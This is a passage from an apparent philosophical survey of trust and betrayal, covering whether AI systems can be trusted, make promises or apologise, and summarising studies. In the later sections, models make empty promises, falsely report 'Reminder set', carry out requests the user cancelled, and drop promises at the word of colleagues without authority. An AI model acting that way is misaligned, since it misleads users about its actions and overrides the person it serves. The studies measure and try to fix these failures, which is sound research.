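Kirton fills the gap with attachment, the need for secure bonds that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth studied in young children. In their experiments, a caregiver left a child in a room, a stranger came in, and the researchers watched how the child behaved when the caregiver returned. Some children sought comfort, some scolded the caregiver, and others gave them the silent treatment. Kirton thinks that adults who feel betrayed go through something similar when they learn that they do not matter to a person,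 or to a group they belong to, in the way they needed to. A dishonest plumber can make people feel this way even without a bond, because he makes them doubt their place among people who look out for one another.

Kirton's account also explains why Yolanda's suspicions protect her so little. Doubting Xavier does not make her need him less. After many affairs she may stop being hurt, but on Kirton's view that will be because she is less attached to him, not because she trusts him less. This is a good answer to Hieronymi's claim that people who doubted a friend had less trust for the friend to betray.

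The account is less convincing when Kirton uses it to explain why commitments bind. Suppose a colleague promises to bring you a CD of his own music, wrongly believing you want it. Kirton says the promise does not bind him, partly because you don't care whether he keeps it. But if commitments bound people only while others cared whether they were kept, Xavier would be free to have affairs once he had hurt Yolanda so often that she stopped minding. It is more natural to say that he is still betraying her, even though she no longer feels betrayed.

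### Taking betrayal out of trust

If betrayal can occur without trust, perhaps it should not be part of the definition of trust, as Israel argues in a later paper on broken trust. On Israel's account, trusting people is just believing that they will follow the norms of their relationship with us, whether as friends, doctors or fellow citizens. When they fail to, we have to decide what to infer about their future behaviour. Feelings of betrayal respond instead to damage to the relationship.

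Holton defined trust by the readiness to feel betrayed. Israel finds it strange to define trust by what happens when it goes wrong, since nobody would define a living thing by what makes it ill. Israel also argues that if trust added nothing to reliance but the chance of being hurt, people would do better just to rely. Holton's climber took her partner's hand instead of a rope, hoping it would bring them closer, but Israel replies that a passing bird could distract her partner but not a rope.

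Several of Israel's cases separate trust from betrayal. One is meant to show trust without betrayal. A customer trusts her bank, and a server failure causes her mortgage payment to bounce. She may reasonably think less of the bank and move her money, but feeling betrayed would be out of place. Another case, like the story of Judas, is meant to show betrayal without trust. A couple have stayed together for years out of inertia. The wife stopped trusting her husband long ago and doesn't expect him to be faithful, yet she rightly feels betrayed when she discovers that he has a girlfriend.

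The bank case proves less than the marriage does. A bank whose server fails does not betray its customers, but one that secretly sold their account details might, so the case shows only that some failures of trusted institutions are not betrayals. Goldberg (2026) observes that people react much more strongly to failures of motivation than to failures of competence, and speak of betrayal mainly when motivation fails. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to groups, so Hawley might have said that the customer merely relied on the bank.

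The marriage shows that people can be betrayed without having trusted. Hawley can agree, because the husband's vows still bind him even though his wife doesn't rely on him to keep them. So the case doesn't support explaining betrayal as damage to the relationship rather than as a broken commitment.

Another of Israel's examples does separate the two. A woman at a dance class trusts her partner not to make advances, but he makes unwanted sexual ones. Israel thinks that she can rightly blame him and feel deeply disappointed, but that feeling betrayed would generally not fit, because the relationship is too thin. By contrast, she could fittingly feel betrayed if a therapist told other people her secrets. Yet betrayal can occur in a very thin relationship, as when a stranger promises to watch your laptop and then steals it. By agreeing to dance with her in a class, the partner arguably committed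 himself to behaving properly, and if he did, it is hard to see why breaking that commitment could not be a betrayal.

Depth does help explain how serious a betrayal is. A husband who cancels lunch and one who has an affair may both have broken their word, but only the affair shows an attitude incompatible with the marriage. Israel makes the same point with a friend who kills your houseplants. You asked her to water them "around 3 times", meaning three times a week, and she watered them three times a day. You may be angry about the plants, but you have no reason to feel betrayed. If she had drowned them to save herself further visits, you might feel differently about the friendship. A commitment account therefore has to consider why someone failed to do what they had undertaken, as well as the failure itself.

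Israel's proposal resolves much of the original puzzle. If trust is a belief, it should be based on evidence, and claims 2 and 3 can both be true. Claim 1 must be rejected, although Israel allows for therapeutic trust. Parents who lend a teenager the house can believe that he is somewhat trustworthy and that trusting him will make him more so, without believing that he will keep every rule. Claim 4 is no longer a problem, since whether it is fitting to feel betrayed never depended on how well the evidence supported the trust. A wife who foolishly trusted her husband and a wife who wisely distrusted hers can both fittingly feel betrayed by an affair.

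Claim 5 is harder to settle because it depends on which norms a relationship includes. Suppose a woman tells her hairdresser about an illness. After ten years of appointments she thinks of the hairdresser as a friend, but the hairdresser thinks of her as a customer who likes to chat, and mentions the illness to the next customer. The hairdresser has broken a confidence if they were friends, but may only have been tactless if they were not. They can't settle this by looking at the norms of their relationship, because they disagree about what kind of relationship they had.

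## Whether AI systems can be trusted or only relied on, 2010 to 2026

The woman and her hairdresser could have been friends, even though they disagreed about whether they were. Many philosophers deny that people can have a relationship with an AI system in which it could betray them, and conclude that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. In 2010 Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes wrote that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to "depart significantly" from trustworthiness between people, as Durán and Pozzi (2025) report in their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*.

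### The argument from betrayal

The usual argument against trust in AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trusting someone opens the truster to betrayal.
2. Nothing can betray a person unless it has motives or can answer for what it does.
3. AI systems have no motives and cannot answer for what they do.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Mark Ryan, Joshua Hatherley and Pepijn Al all argue along these lines, but they put the weight in different places.

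Ryan (2020) considers several accounts of trust. On affective accounts such as Jones's, the truster expects the other party to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them, and Ryan thinks an AI system has no feelings that could be moved. On normative accounts, the trusted party ought to come through and deserves blame if it doesn't, and Ryan thinks an AI system cannot deserve blame. That leaves the rational choice account, on which trusting means calculating that another party will probably do what one expects. Ryan thinks this calculation, which people can make about software, amounts only to reliance, because the account can't explain why people sometimes feel betrayed and not just disappointed.

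Ryan's case therefore depends heavily on premise 1, which is a test of whether an account describes trust at all. Israel defines trust without reference to betrayal and so would reject the test, though Israel's account still requires a relationship with norms.

Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI*, which first appeared in 2020, rests on premise 3. Hatherley denies that AI systems have goodwill and argues that they cannot bear obligations. If an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, it would be misguided to blame the system. People would instead hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. The point about obligations matters more, because Hawley's account doesn't require goodwill. A plumber who has taken a job is committed to mending your pipes even if he dislikes you, but something that can't answer for its conduct can't have commitments.

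Hatherley also has a practical worry. If AI systems come to diagnose illness better than doctors, doctors ought to defer to them, and patients would then depend on judgements they could rely on but not trust.

Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, starts from the purpose of trust. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives her an extra reason to keep a secret, and people make themselves less vulnerable by giving each other such reasons. A viewer's trust doesn't improve YouTube's recommendations, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't change the next route. Al's version of premise 2 is that people can trust only something able to respond to their trust. Al thinks this includes dogs and also hospitals, whose staff can respond to patients' trust, but not a parrot that talks on command.

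The example of dogs makes this position hard to apply to language models, because an assistant may also behave differently when a user says she is trusting it. Al could say that the assistant is only following a command, like the parrot. The argument would then depend on why a system responds, not whether it does. Google Maps does little to answer that question, because its users can't tell it that they are counting on it.

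Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without medical qualifications. Durán and Pozzi point out that her patients very likely trusted her, because they didn't know she was unqualified. People can also trust an AI system if they wrongly believe it has motives or can answer for what it does. The argument supports at most the claims that such trust is misplaced, as Ryan describes it, and that feeling betrayed by the system itself is never fitting.

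Some philosophers reject premise 3 and hold that AI systems have enough agency to be trusted. Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI systems to the Berlin key, which nobody can take out of the lock without locking the door. They call the key an agent in a minimal sense because it helps enforce a rule, and they think AI systems are agents in at least that sense. But a tenant who gets locked out has no grounds for complaint against the key, and Durán and Pozzi similarly doubt that minimal agency makes a system responsible for anything.

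### Relying without asking questions

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) argues that we can trust objects as well as agents. In Nguyen's view, to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. A climber who trusts her rope puts her weight on it straight away and tends to dismiss any doubts. If she keeps inspecting the rope as she climbs, she relies on it without trusting it. Nguyen thinks this unquestioning attitude lets us make other people and things part of our own agency, much as a violinist does with a bow.

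This explains why objects can seem to betray us. A violinist whose bow snaps during a concert, or someone who feels the ground move in an earthquake, is more than disappointed, because something they had stopped thinking about has suddenly failed. A user who no longer reads the messages an AI assistant sends could feel the same shock on learning that the assistant had mentioned an illness in a message to an employer.

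But a shock isn't a betrayal, as Yolanda's unfaithful partner and John's empty fridge showed. The attitude Nguyen describes helps explain how surprised people are when things go wrong, but not whether anyone owed them something. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours would also have trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would be on time, which reverses the usual verdict on them.

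Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò give a similar account of trust in AI. A doctor may at first check a system's treatment recommendations carefully. On their view, she begins to trust the system, in a simple sense, once she is ready to rely on it without checking. Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up the checks should turn reliance into trust. Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep doesn't check it either, and this is a standard case of mere reliance.

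### Giving a system discretion

Baier held that trusting people means leaving them some freedom to decide how to look after what we care about. In 2022 Nickel applied a similar idea to medical AI. A doctor might let a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She predicts that its estimates will be good, and she also thinks the system should produce good estimates, since that is its purpose. In Nickel's view, the moral obligation falls on the system's designers and developers rather than on the system, and the doctor trusts them "through the AI application".

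This lets Nickel keep normative expectations without claiming that software owes anyone anything. If the developers knew that the estimates were poor and sold the system anyway, the doctor could fittingly feel betrayed by them.

Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's view leaves it unclear whom or what the doctor trusts. If only the developers can answer for the system, the view seems to become the same as Margit Sutrop's, that people who speak of trusting AI really mean trusting the people and institutions behind it. They argue against Sutrop that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. That may excuse the developers for some failures, but it is no reason to transfer the trust to the system. Customers likewise trust a restaurant rather than its oysters, even though the restaurant can't foresee every bad one.

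*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts Nickel's account and examines when people misplace such trust. A patient might follow a good system's advice only because it is convenient. This does her no harm, but the same habit could lead her to follow a dangerous system. Someone else might come to trust a system because a single recommendation happens to match medical guidelines. The article's example is Watson for Oncology, which suggested overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients.

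A doctor who gives a system discretion therefore needs evidence that it works. Looking inside the system may not provide that evidence. Durán and Pozzi describe a neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Even if researchers could show which facial features the network had used, they would not understand the causes of crime or have reason to believe the results.

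As an alternative, Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if they have good indications that the system is reliable. These include technical tests, the science its developers drew on, and debate among experts. For example, a machine-learning system from BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients.

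A reliable system can still fail. If a well-tested one misses a cancer, the patient may suffer terribly even though nobody has betrayed her.

### Choosing what "trust" should mean

Nguyen and Hatherley may be using the word "trust" for different things. The philosopher Juri Viehoff therefore asks which concept of trust would be best for people to have. Nguyen's concept would help us notice when we have stopped checking something, while Hatherley's would help us notice when we can appeal to what someone owes us. Viehoff finds neither clearly better, as long as everyone uses the same concept and knows which one it is.

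People may confuse trust with reliance. They might call a system trustworthy because they no longer check it, and then assume that it cares about them or can take the blame. In 2018 Joanna Bryson warned that companies would try to escape liability by blaming harm on a system's autonomy. But Viehoff thinks that refusing to speak of trust in AI makes it harder to criticize. If nobody can trust an AI system, nobody can distrust it either, and "I don't rely on it" is a weak protest against a product that people have little choice but to use.

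Little seems to be lost, because people can still distrust the company, which can change the product. Viehoff also accepts that resentment may be useful without being fitting. Resenting an AI system might push its maker to improve it, but that is not evidence that the system wronged anyone. Hieronymi made a parallel point about belief.

Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, rejects both sides of the dispute. Donati thinks that dealing with a self-driving car involves more than reliance on an object, because a faulty car can kill, while a faulty thermostat makes a house uncomfortable. But a faulty bridge can kill too, and that danger affects how careful its builders ought to be without giving the bridge any duties.

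### What a system ought to do

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, go further than Nickel and argue that AI systems themselves have obligations. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a thing can have obligations because it has a function. The heart's function is to pump blood, so it ought to beat at a certain rate. Likewise, an AI system ought to do what its designers made it for, at least when it is working normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody installs in a car therefore violates no obligation.

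Fei Song objected that this view implies AI systems could betray us, which she thinks is impossible. She proposes instead that people can trust a network of people and machines if its people are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every person means well and every machine works, and that betrayal by a network is no easier to accept than betrayal by an AI system.

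They also deny that Song's objection follows from their view. The objection assumes that people may trust anything that is trustworthy. But suppose a joker plants evidence everywhere that an honest man is a crook. The man is still trustworthy, although nobody who has seen the evidence should trust him. This is correct, but it doesn't help them much, because they want people to trust good diagnostic systems, and nobody has planted evidence against those.

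Kelp and Simion also argue, more boldly, that betrayal by AI isn't absurd. They use Hawley's case of a colleague who brings extra food to show that people feel betrayed when normative expectations (about what someone ought to do) fail, and disappointed when predictive ones (about what someone will do) fail. An AI system ought to fulfil its function, so users can have normative expectations of it and it can betray them. Kelp and Simion add that people readily say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's rusty one. They count it against a theory if it implies that all these people are mistaken.

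This answer would also imply that an alarm clock betrays its owner when it fails to ring, since its function is to ring at the time she sets and so it ought to. But "ought" can refer either to how something should work or to what someone owes another person. A heart that stops isn't working as it ought to, but it hasn't wronged anybody. A colleague who has promised to bring you lunch owes it *to you*, so you can complain if he forgets or release him from the promise beforehand. Dong-yong Choi, another critic, similarly denies that having a function is enough to oblige a system to fulfil it.

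Another difficulty for Kelp and Simion's account is that a system can work well at something bad for its users. Carter discusses YouTube's recommender system, whose function he takes to be keeping people watching. If it does this superbly by promoting conspiracy theories, it meets all its obligations, and Kelp and Simion seem to have to call it perfectly trustworthy. They could reply that only the function of representing the world accurately creates obligations, but Carter argues that a recommender or a program that writes code would then be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Rune Nyrup also raises the objection about conspiracy theories.

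Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. They compare it to a gangster who is a terrible person but a trustworthy gang member, because he promptly carries out any killing his boss orders. In their view, moral norms may give people reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

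The comparison helps their critics, because the gangster's boss can trust him but his victims can't. YouTube might trust the recommender to hold viewers' attention, but the viewers were counting on it for something else. If a system's obligations come from its function, they depend on its designers' aims, which users may never learn. An assistant designed to tell employers everything would then meet its obligations by disclosing a user's illness.

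Nyrup proposes that a system's obligations come instead from the norms that ought to govern the social practices in which it plays a human-like role. Kelp and Simion reply that machines have replaced people in factories too, and nobody thinks those machines have moral duties. Their reply is fair if the duties are supposed to be the machine's, but the norms of medicine or secretarial work could still determine what users may expect of the people who give a machine that work.

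### What people feel when a machine lets them down

People seem to dislike the possibility of betrayal enough to give up money to avoid it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, compared a gamble on a stranger's choice with the same gamble on chance. According to *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), a player in this experiment could keep $10 or hand it to a stranger, who then received $30. The stranger could split the $30 equally or keep $22 and return $8. Players stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk.

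Someone who cared only about her average winnings would hand over the money if 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) was greater than 10, where *p* is the probability of getting $15. That is true whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, whether a stranger or a lottery decides. But Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that players required a higher *p* when a stranger decided than when a lottery did.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and called it betrayal aversion. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, players generally wanted a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a good result before taking the risk when the outcome was random. In the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, they wanted 10 to 20 percentage points more when another person decided the outcome.

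Perhaps the players in these games minded losing through another person's choice more than losing through bad luck. They were not just avoiding broken promises, because the strangers they played with had promised nothing.

If that is right, and a robot's decision seems more like luck than like a person's choice, people should be more willing to risk money on robots. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019), in *Trust in humans and robots*, tested people's behaviour towards robots that copied decisions humans had made in similar situations. People invested about as much in the robots as in humans. Their social emotions differed between the two, depending partly on whether the outcome affected another person, but their non-social emotions did not. Betrayal aversion may have made people more willing to invest in the robots, but people also like to benefit someone else, which a robot doesn't let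 them do, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

People may see a language model's choices as less like luck than a simple robot's. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 15 men and 15 women aged 18 to 29 play the prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. Each participant played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, which the researchers described as a human, a rule-based AI program and a language model. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo actually made the choices for all three.

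Participants cooperated in 54 per cent of rounds with the supposed human and in just under 48 per cent with each supposed machine. But they reacted very differently to the two machines. After the language model defected in the final round, one participant said, "It is very clever, but I am very angry." Another felt nothing when the rule-based program defected, because its moves were "just the fixed choices of code".

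The researchers asked participants which machine they condemned more on moral grounds for betraying them, and 25 of the 30 chose the language model. They explained that it seemed to act intentionally, that its complexity made them suspicious, or that they had expected more of it. The supposed human was not an option, so the result doesn't show whether people condemn a language model more or less than they would a person.

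The deception makes this study especially helpful for judging whether such anger is fitting. Participants were angry when they believed they were playing a language model and indifferent when they believed they were playing a rule-based program, but they were playing the same model both times. Either their anger or their indifference was therefore mistaken, depending on whether the model's defections deserved moral condemnation. The model had also not promised to cooperate, and even a human player who defects in the last round of a game played for money has arguably not betrayed anyone.

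A complaint that an AI system did its job badly requires only that someone relied on it, and does not accuse it of betrayal. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people about language models. When asked the most general questions, only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour. Banks then showed them mock conversations with a chatbot. In the one meant to depict betrayal, the chatbot answers a question and then reveals that it is also using the whole chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. Across the conversations, participants' objections mostly matched the moral value that the chatbot was meant to violate, but some were about social friction or a failure to perform.

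People also report feeling betrayed by companies that use AI. In an experiment with about 400 participants, *AI-washing* (2025) varied whether a firm used AI and whether it said that it did. Feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when the firm used AI but denied it, and 4.37 when it truthfully said it used none. They averaged 5.20 when the firm falsely claimed to use AI and 5.06 when it truthfully said it did, which was not a significant difference. The first difference looks like a reaction to being deceived, but the 5.06 is for a firm that deceived nobody, so the ratings probably reflect some dislike of AI as well as a sense of betrayal.

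Surveys could provide indirect evidence of whether a feeling of betrayal is fitting. If an unspoken commitment depends partly on what people in a given position normally expect of each other, then surveying those expectations can help establish what the commitment is. For example, researchers could ask users and developers, before anything has gone wrong, whether an assistant may mention a user's illness to an employer. Their answers would be better evidence of what anyone owed the user than a rating of how betrayed the user felt afterwards.

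## Promises that AI systems make in words, 2021 to 2026

When an assistant has told its user "I won't mention this", as in version A of the disclosed illness, we can tell what it was supposed to do without a survey. A person who said those words would have made a promise, but it is less clear whether an AI system that produces them has made one.

### What a promise gives someone

Suppose your neighbour promises to mow your lawn on Saturday. You now have better evidence that someone will mow it, since people do most of what they promise. You also have a claim on her, and you can release her from the promise. Löhr (2025) points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that she owes the mowing to you and not to the rest of the community, so you can hold her to account in a way that a passer-by can't.

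Someone's promise can give you a claim on them without much evidence that the promise will be kept, as when a neighbour forgets most of what she promises. A weather forecast gives you evidence but no claim. On Hawley's account of trust, betrayal depends on the commitment, and therefore on the claim.

An AI system's words can be evidence even if it can't make promises. If a reminder nearly always follows when an assistant says "I'll remind you at nine", its user can plan on the reminder. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong, because a low reading on a thermometer that has passed every test is a good reason to believe that it is cold outside, whoever made the thermometer. The requirement is more plausible for a user's claim to what was promised,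 since the user can't hold anyone to a promise if nobody answers for it.

### Whether a chatbot can promise

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether chatbots can *assert* things, and only some of their arguments carry over to promises. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but they think such a model still fails the second.

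Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain why. For Butlin and Viebahn, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility isn't bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button, but still can't be sanctioned.

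If this argument applies to promises, it better explains why they are good evidence of what someone will do than why they are binding. People who break their word lose others' trust, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. But a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still promise you his watch, and he then owes it to you. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that, unlike the thermometer, he still cares about other things.

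Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like asserting that she went there, although she may barely grasp what her listener knows and doesn't worry about her reputation. Chatbots, too, have some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them to some degree. In two Llama models, for example, researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and they could make the models treat false statements as true by shifting that activity.

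In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) doubt that speech acts, including promises, come in degrees. Williams and Bayne have a good reply about assertion, since children seem to learn to assert gradually, but promises are harder to divide. If a three-year-old promises to keep a surprise party secret and then blurts it out, few people would say that she was under half an obligation. A "proto-promise" could be weak evidence, but it is hard to see how it could give someone half a claim to have it kept.

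A person or organization may make the promise through the machine. Green and Michel imagine robot traffic police that can decide whether to fine a driver or only warn him. They argue that the robot speaks for the police department, as long as it stays within the department's commitments. Philip Nickel had earlier compared talking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says.

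Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has nobody in the father's position, because no person chose or approved the sentence. They also report Butlin and Viebahn's objection that someone who reads out a script only passes on another person's words, while a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions about what her employer thinks. If chatbots are like the spokesperson, they need the abilities that the appeal to someone else was meant to make unnecessary.

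Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa, sold with a warning that it may need a year to learn its owner's preferences. Alexa "promises" to buy a new product when it comes out, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the program, and the company never made that promise. Löhr concludes that the user has nobody to hold to the promise, and calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We must then either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept that they don't really speak.

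Löhr lets the company off too lightly. A shop that sends out a trainee who promises customers whatever they ask for can't excuse itself by saying that he is still learning. If Amazon knew that Alexa made promises it might not keep, the user can complain about how Amazon built and sold the device. But Löhr is right that this leaves a different complaint, "you promised me", unanswered. Calling Alexa "responsible" would not answer it either, unless Alexa could do some of what responsible people do, such as make amends.

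### Saying sorry

Chatbots also apologise readily. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot said it was really sorry before asking what the question was about, and added that the user's trust was important to it.

Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, in which the person accepts blame, feels sorrow and promises not to repeat the act, among other features. Smith treats this as an ideal that many real apologies fall short of. Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots can't apologise in any weighty sense, and that their apologies are at most like the recorded one a bank plays while you're on hold.

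They argue that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which is too quick given the evidence Williams and Bayne cite. Their better argument is that an apology normally includes a commitment to change, and a chatbot that keeps nothing from a conversation can't act on one. If it does better next time, that isn't because it decided to when it apologised. They add that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is groundless.

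*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) suggests that people who talk to chatbots engage in a kind of make-believe that can still teach them about the world. Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertions but not for apologies. Someone who treats a chatbot's answer as a statement may find out when a film starts. If she treats its apology as real, she learns only make-believe facts about the chatbot, unless it apologises more for worse mistakes and not at all when it was right.

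A promise resembles an assertion in one respect and an apology in another. A make-believe promise such as "I'll remind you at nine" can still tell the user what will happen at nine, as an assertion can. But it doesn't give her the right to hold anyone to it, as a real promise would.

An apology could still be evidence of what a system will do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested this by having four models each play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The players were told how the previous round had gone, could apologise, and then chose their next moves. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, but went on defecting even when that player cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both had cooperated. In a second experiment, players could give up some of their payoff as compensation. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1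 Pro had defected against a cooperator and apologised with compensation, both players then cooperated, but this didn't happen with Claude or Mistral. How well an apology predicts the next move therefore depends on which model is apologising.

### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that runs only when its user writes can't remind her of anything tomorrow. If it says that it will, it makes what Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call an empty commitment, meaning a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry out. They distinguish three reasons why a promise may be empty:

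- **Capability:** the system has no means of doing the thing, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool.
- **Timing:** the system won't be running when the time comes, as with tomorrow's reminder.
- **Agency:** someone else would have to act, as in "A colleague will call you back", and the system can't ask them to.

They also counted two other failures: saying "Reminder set" when the system had set none, and promising a reminder without using an available reminder tool.

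The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," and tried each in five set-ups. In one, the model had no tools, and in another it had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff. They tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and separately OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

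The four small models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made empty promises in 37.2 per cent and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7 per cent. Their individual failure rates ranged from 35.5 to 59.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, and usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how the user could do it.

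GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Human reviewers found that the automatic checking flagged too many replies, but even if every disputed flag was a mistake, the small models still failed at least 31.5 per cent of the time. Their failure rate also depends on the mix of requests, because they failed more often on requests the researchers wrote from templates (51.7 per cent) than on those from a collection of voice-assistant commands (26.2 per cent).

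When the small models had a scheduler, they failed in 14.8 per cent of responses. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details, they failed to use the scheduler for only 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it. The researchers didn't check whether the models had entered the right time, but "I'll remind you at nine" was much better evidence that a reminder would come than it was in the set-up without tools. Without a scheduler, there will be no reminder, whatever the chatbot promises. Users often can't tell which set-up they are using, and those who believe the promise may not set an alarm.

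Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The first stated facts about when the model runs and what it can do. The second added instructions to use the right tool or say no. In the third, a checker looked at each reply and made the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Refusals of possible requests, with scheduler |
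|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts takes almost no effort, but it helped only when the model had no way to set a reminder. Instructions made some models refuse to set reminders that they could have set. Rewriting the reply worked best, but it only removed the promise and did not set the reminder. None of the fixes made the models use the scheduler more reliably. They made the models' promises better evidence mainly by removing those the models would not keep.

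### Who can cancel a promise

To keep its promises, an AI system also has to track which ones still apply. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. In one scenario, Alice asks the team's assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Later, someone calls off the booking. It may be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The chat moves on to other topics, the agenda becomes final, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

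The researchers hold that, because the assistant made the promise to Alice, only Alice, or someone whom she or the operator's policy authorises, can release the assistant from it. They wrote 1,440 such episodes, used 360 to tune the test, and reported how six models did on the other 1,080.

The small model Qwen3.5-9B went ahead in 69 per cent of cases after Alice had directly cancelled. Typically it acknowledged the cancellation, then did what she had cancelled a few messages later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never did this. But when a colleague with no authority directly told them to cancel, they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of cases, mostly without asking Alice. Obedience explains only some of these cases, because the two models also dropped 31 and 17 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled. Some of those came from a task in which the request left out the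 text the assistant was supposed to post.

Colleagues could also revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. When a colleague said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67 per cent of cases, while the sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8 per cent.

The researchers then added a written rule that only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it. This fixed most of the problem in the larger models. Across all direct and indirect attempts to cancel without authority, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of dropping the promise without asking Alice fell from 64 to 21 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 28 to 1 per cent. But the rule hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, which carried out 62 per cent of the promises that Alice or her chosen colleague had cancelled, down from 67 per cent. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, got worse, from 21 to 49 per cent.

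Letting the models keep their own record of promises had nearly the opposite effect. Without the written rule, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6 per cent of cancelled promises when it kept a record, down from 67 per cent, and Gemma-4-12B carried out 4 per cent, down from 53 per cent. But when someone with no right to cancel a promise tried to do so, the models recorded the cancellation in 42 to 85 per cent of cases, and then tended to act on it. With both the rule and the record, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, up from 49 per cent with the rule alone. The other four models that kept a record improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be chance.

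A record that says only whom the assistant owes is not enough. When researchers gave Gemma-4-12B such a record, it carried out 74 per cent of cancelled promises instead of 53 per cent, because the record still listed them as open.

Without the rule, the larger models treated a promise to Alice much like an instruction, which the next speaker could replace. With the rule, they mostly behaved as if Alice had a claim that only she could give up. This behavior makes their promises more useful to her, but it doesn't show that they owe her anything, since they may only be following the operator's instructions.

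### Version A of the disclosed illness

"I won't mention this" is a promise *not* to do something, so keeping it takes no scheduler. A chatbot that never ran again would keep it automatically. But the assistant in version A runs again when it writes to the employer, and the promise can affect that message only if the assistant has some record of it. The illness could end up in the message in at least three ways.

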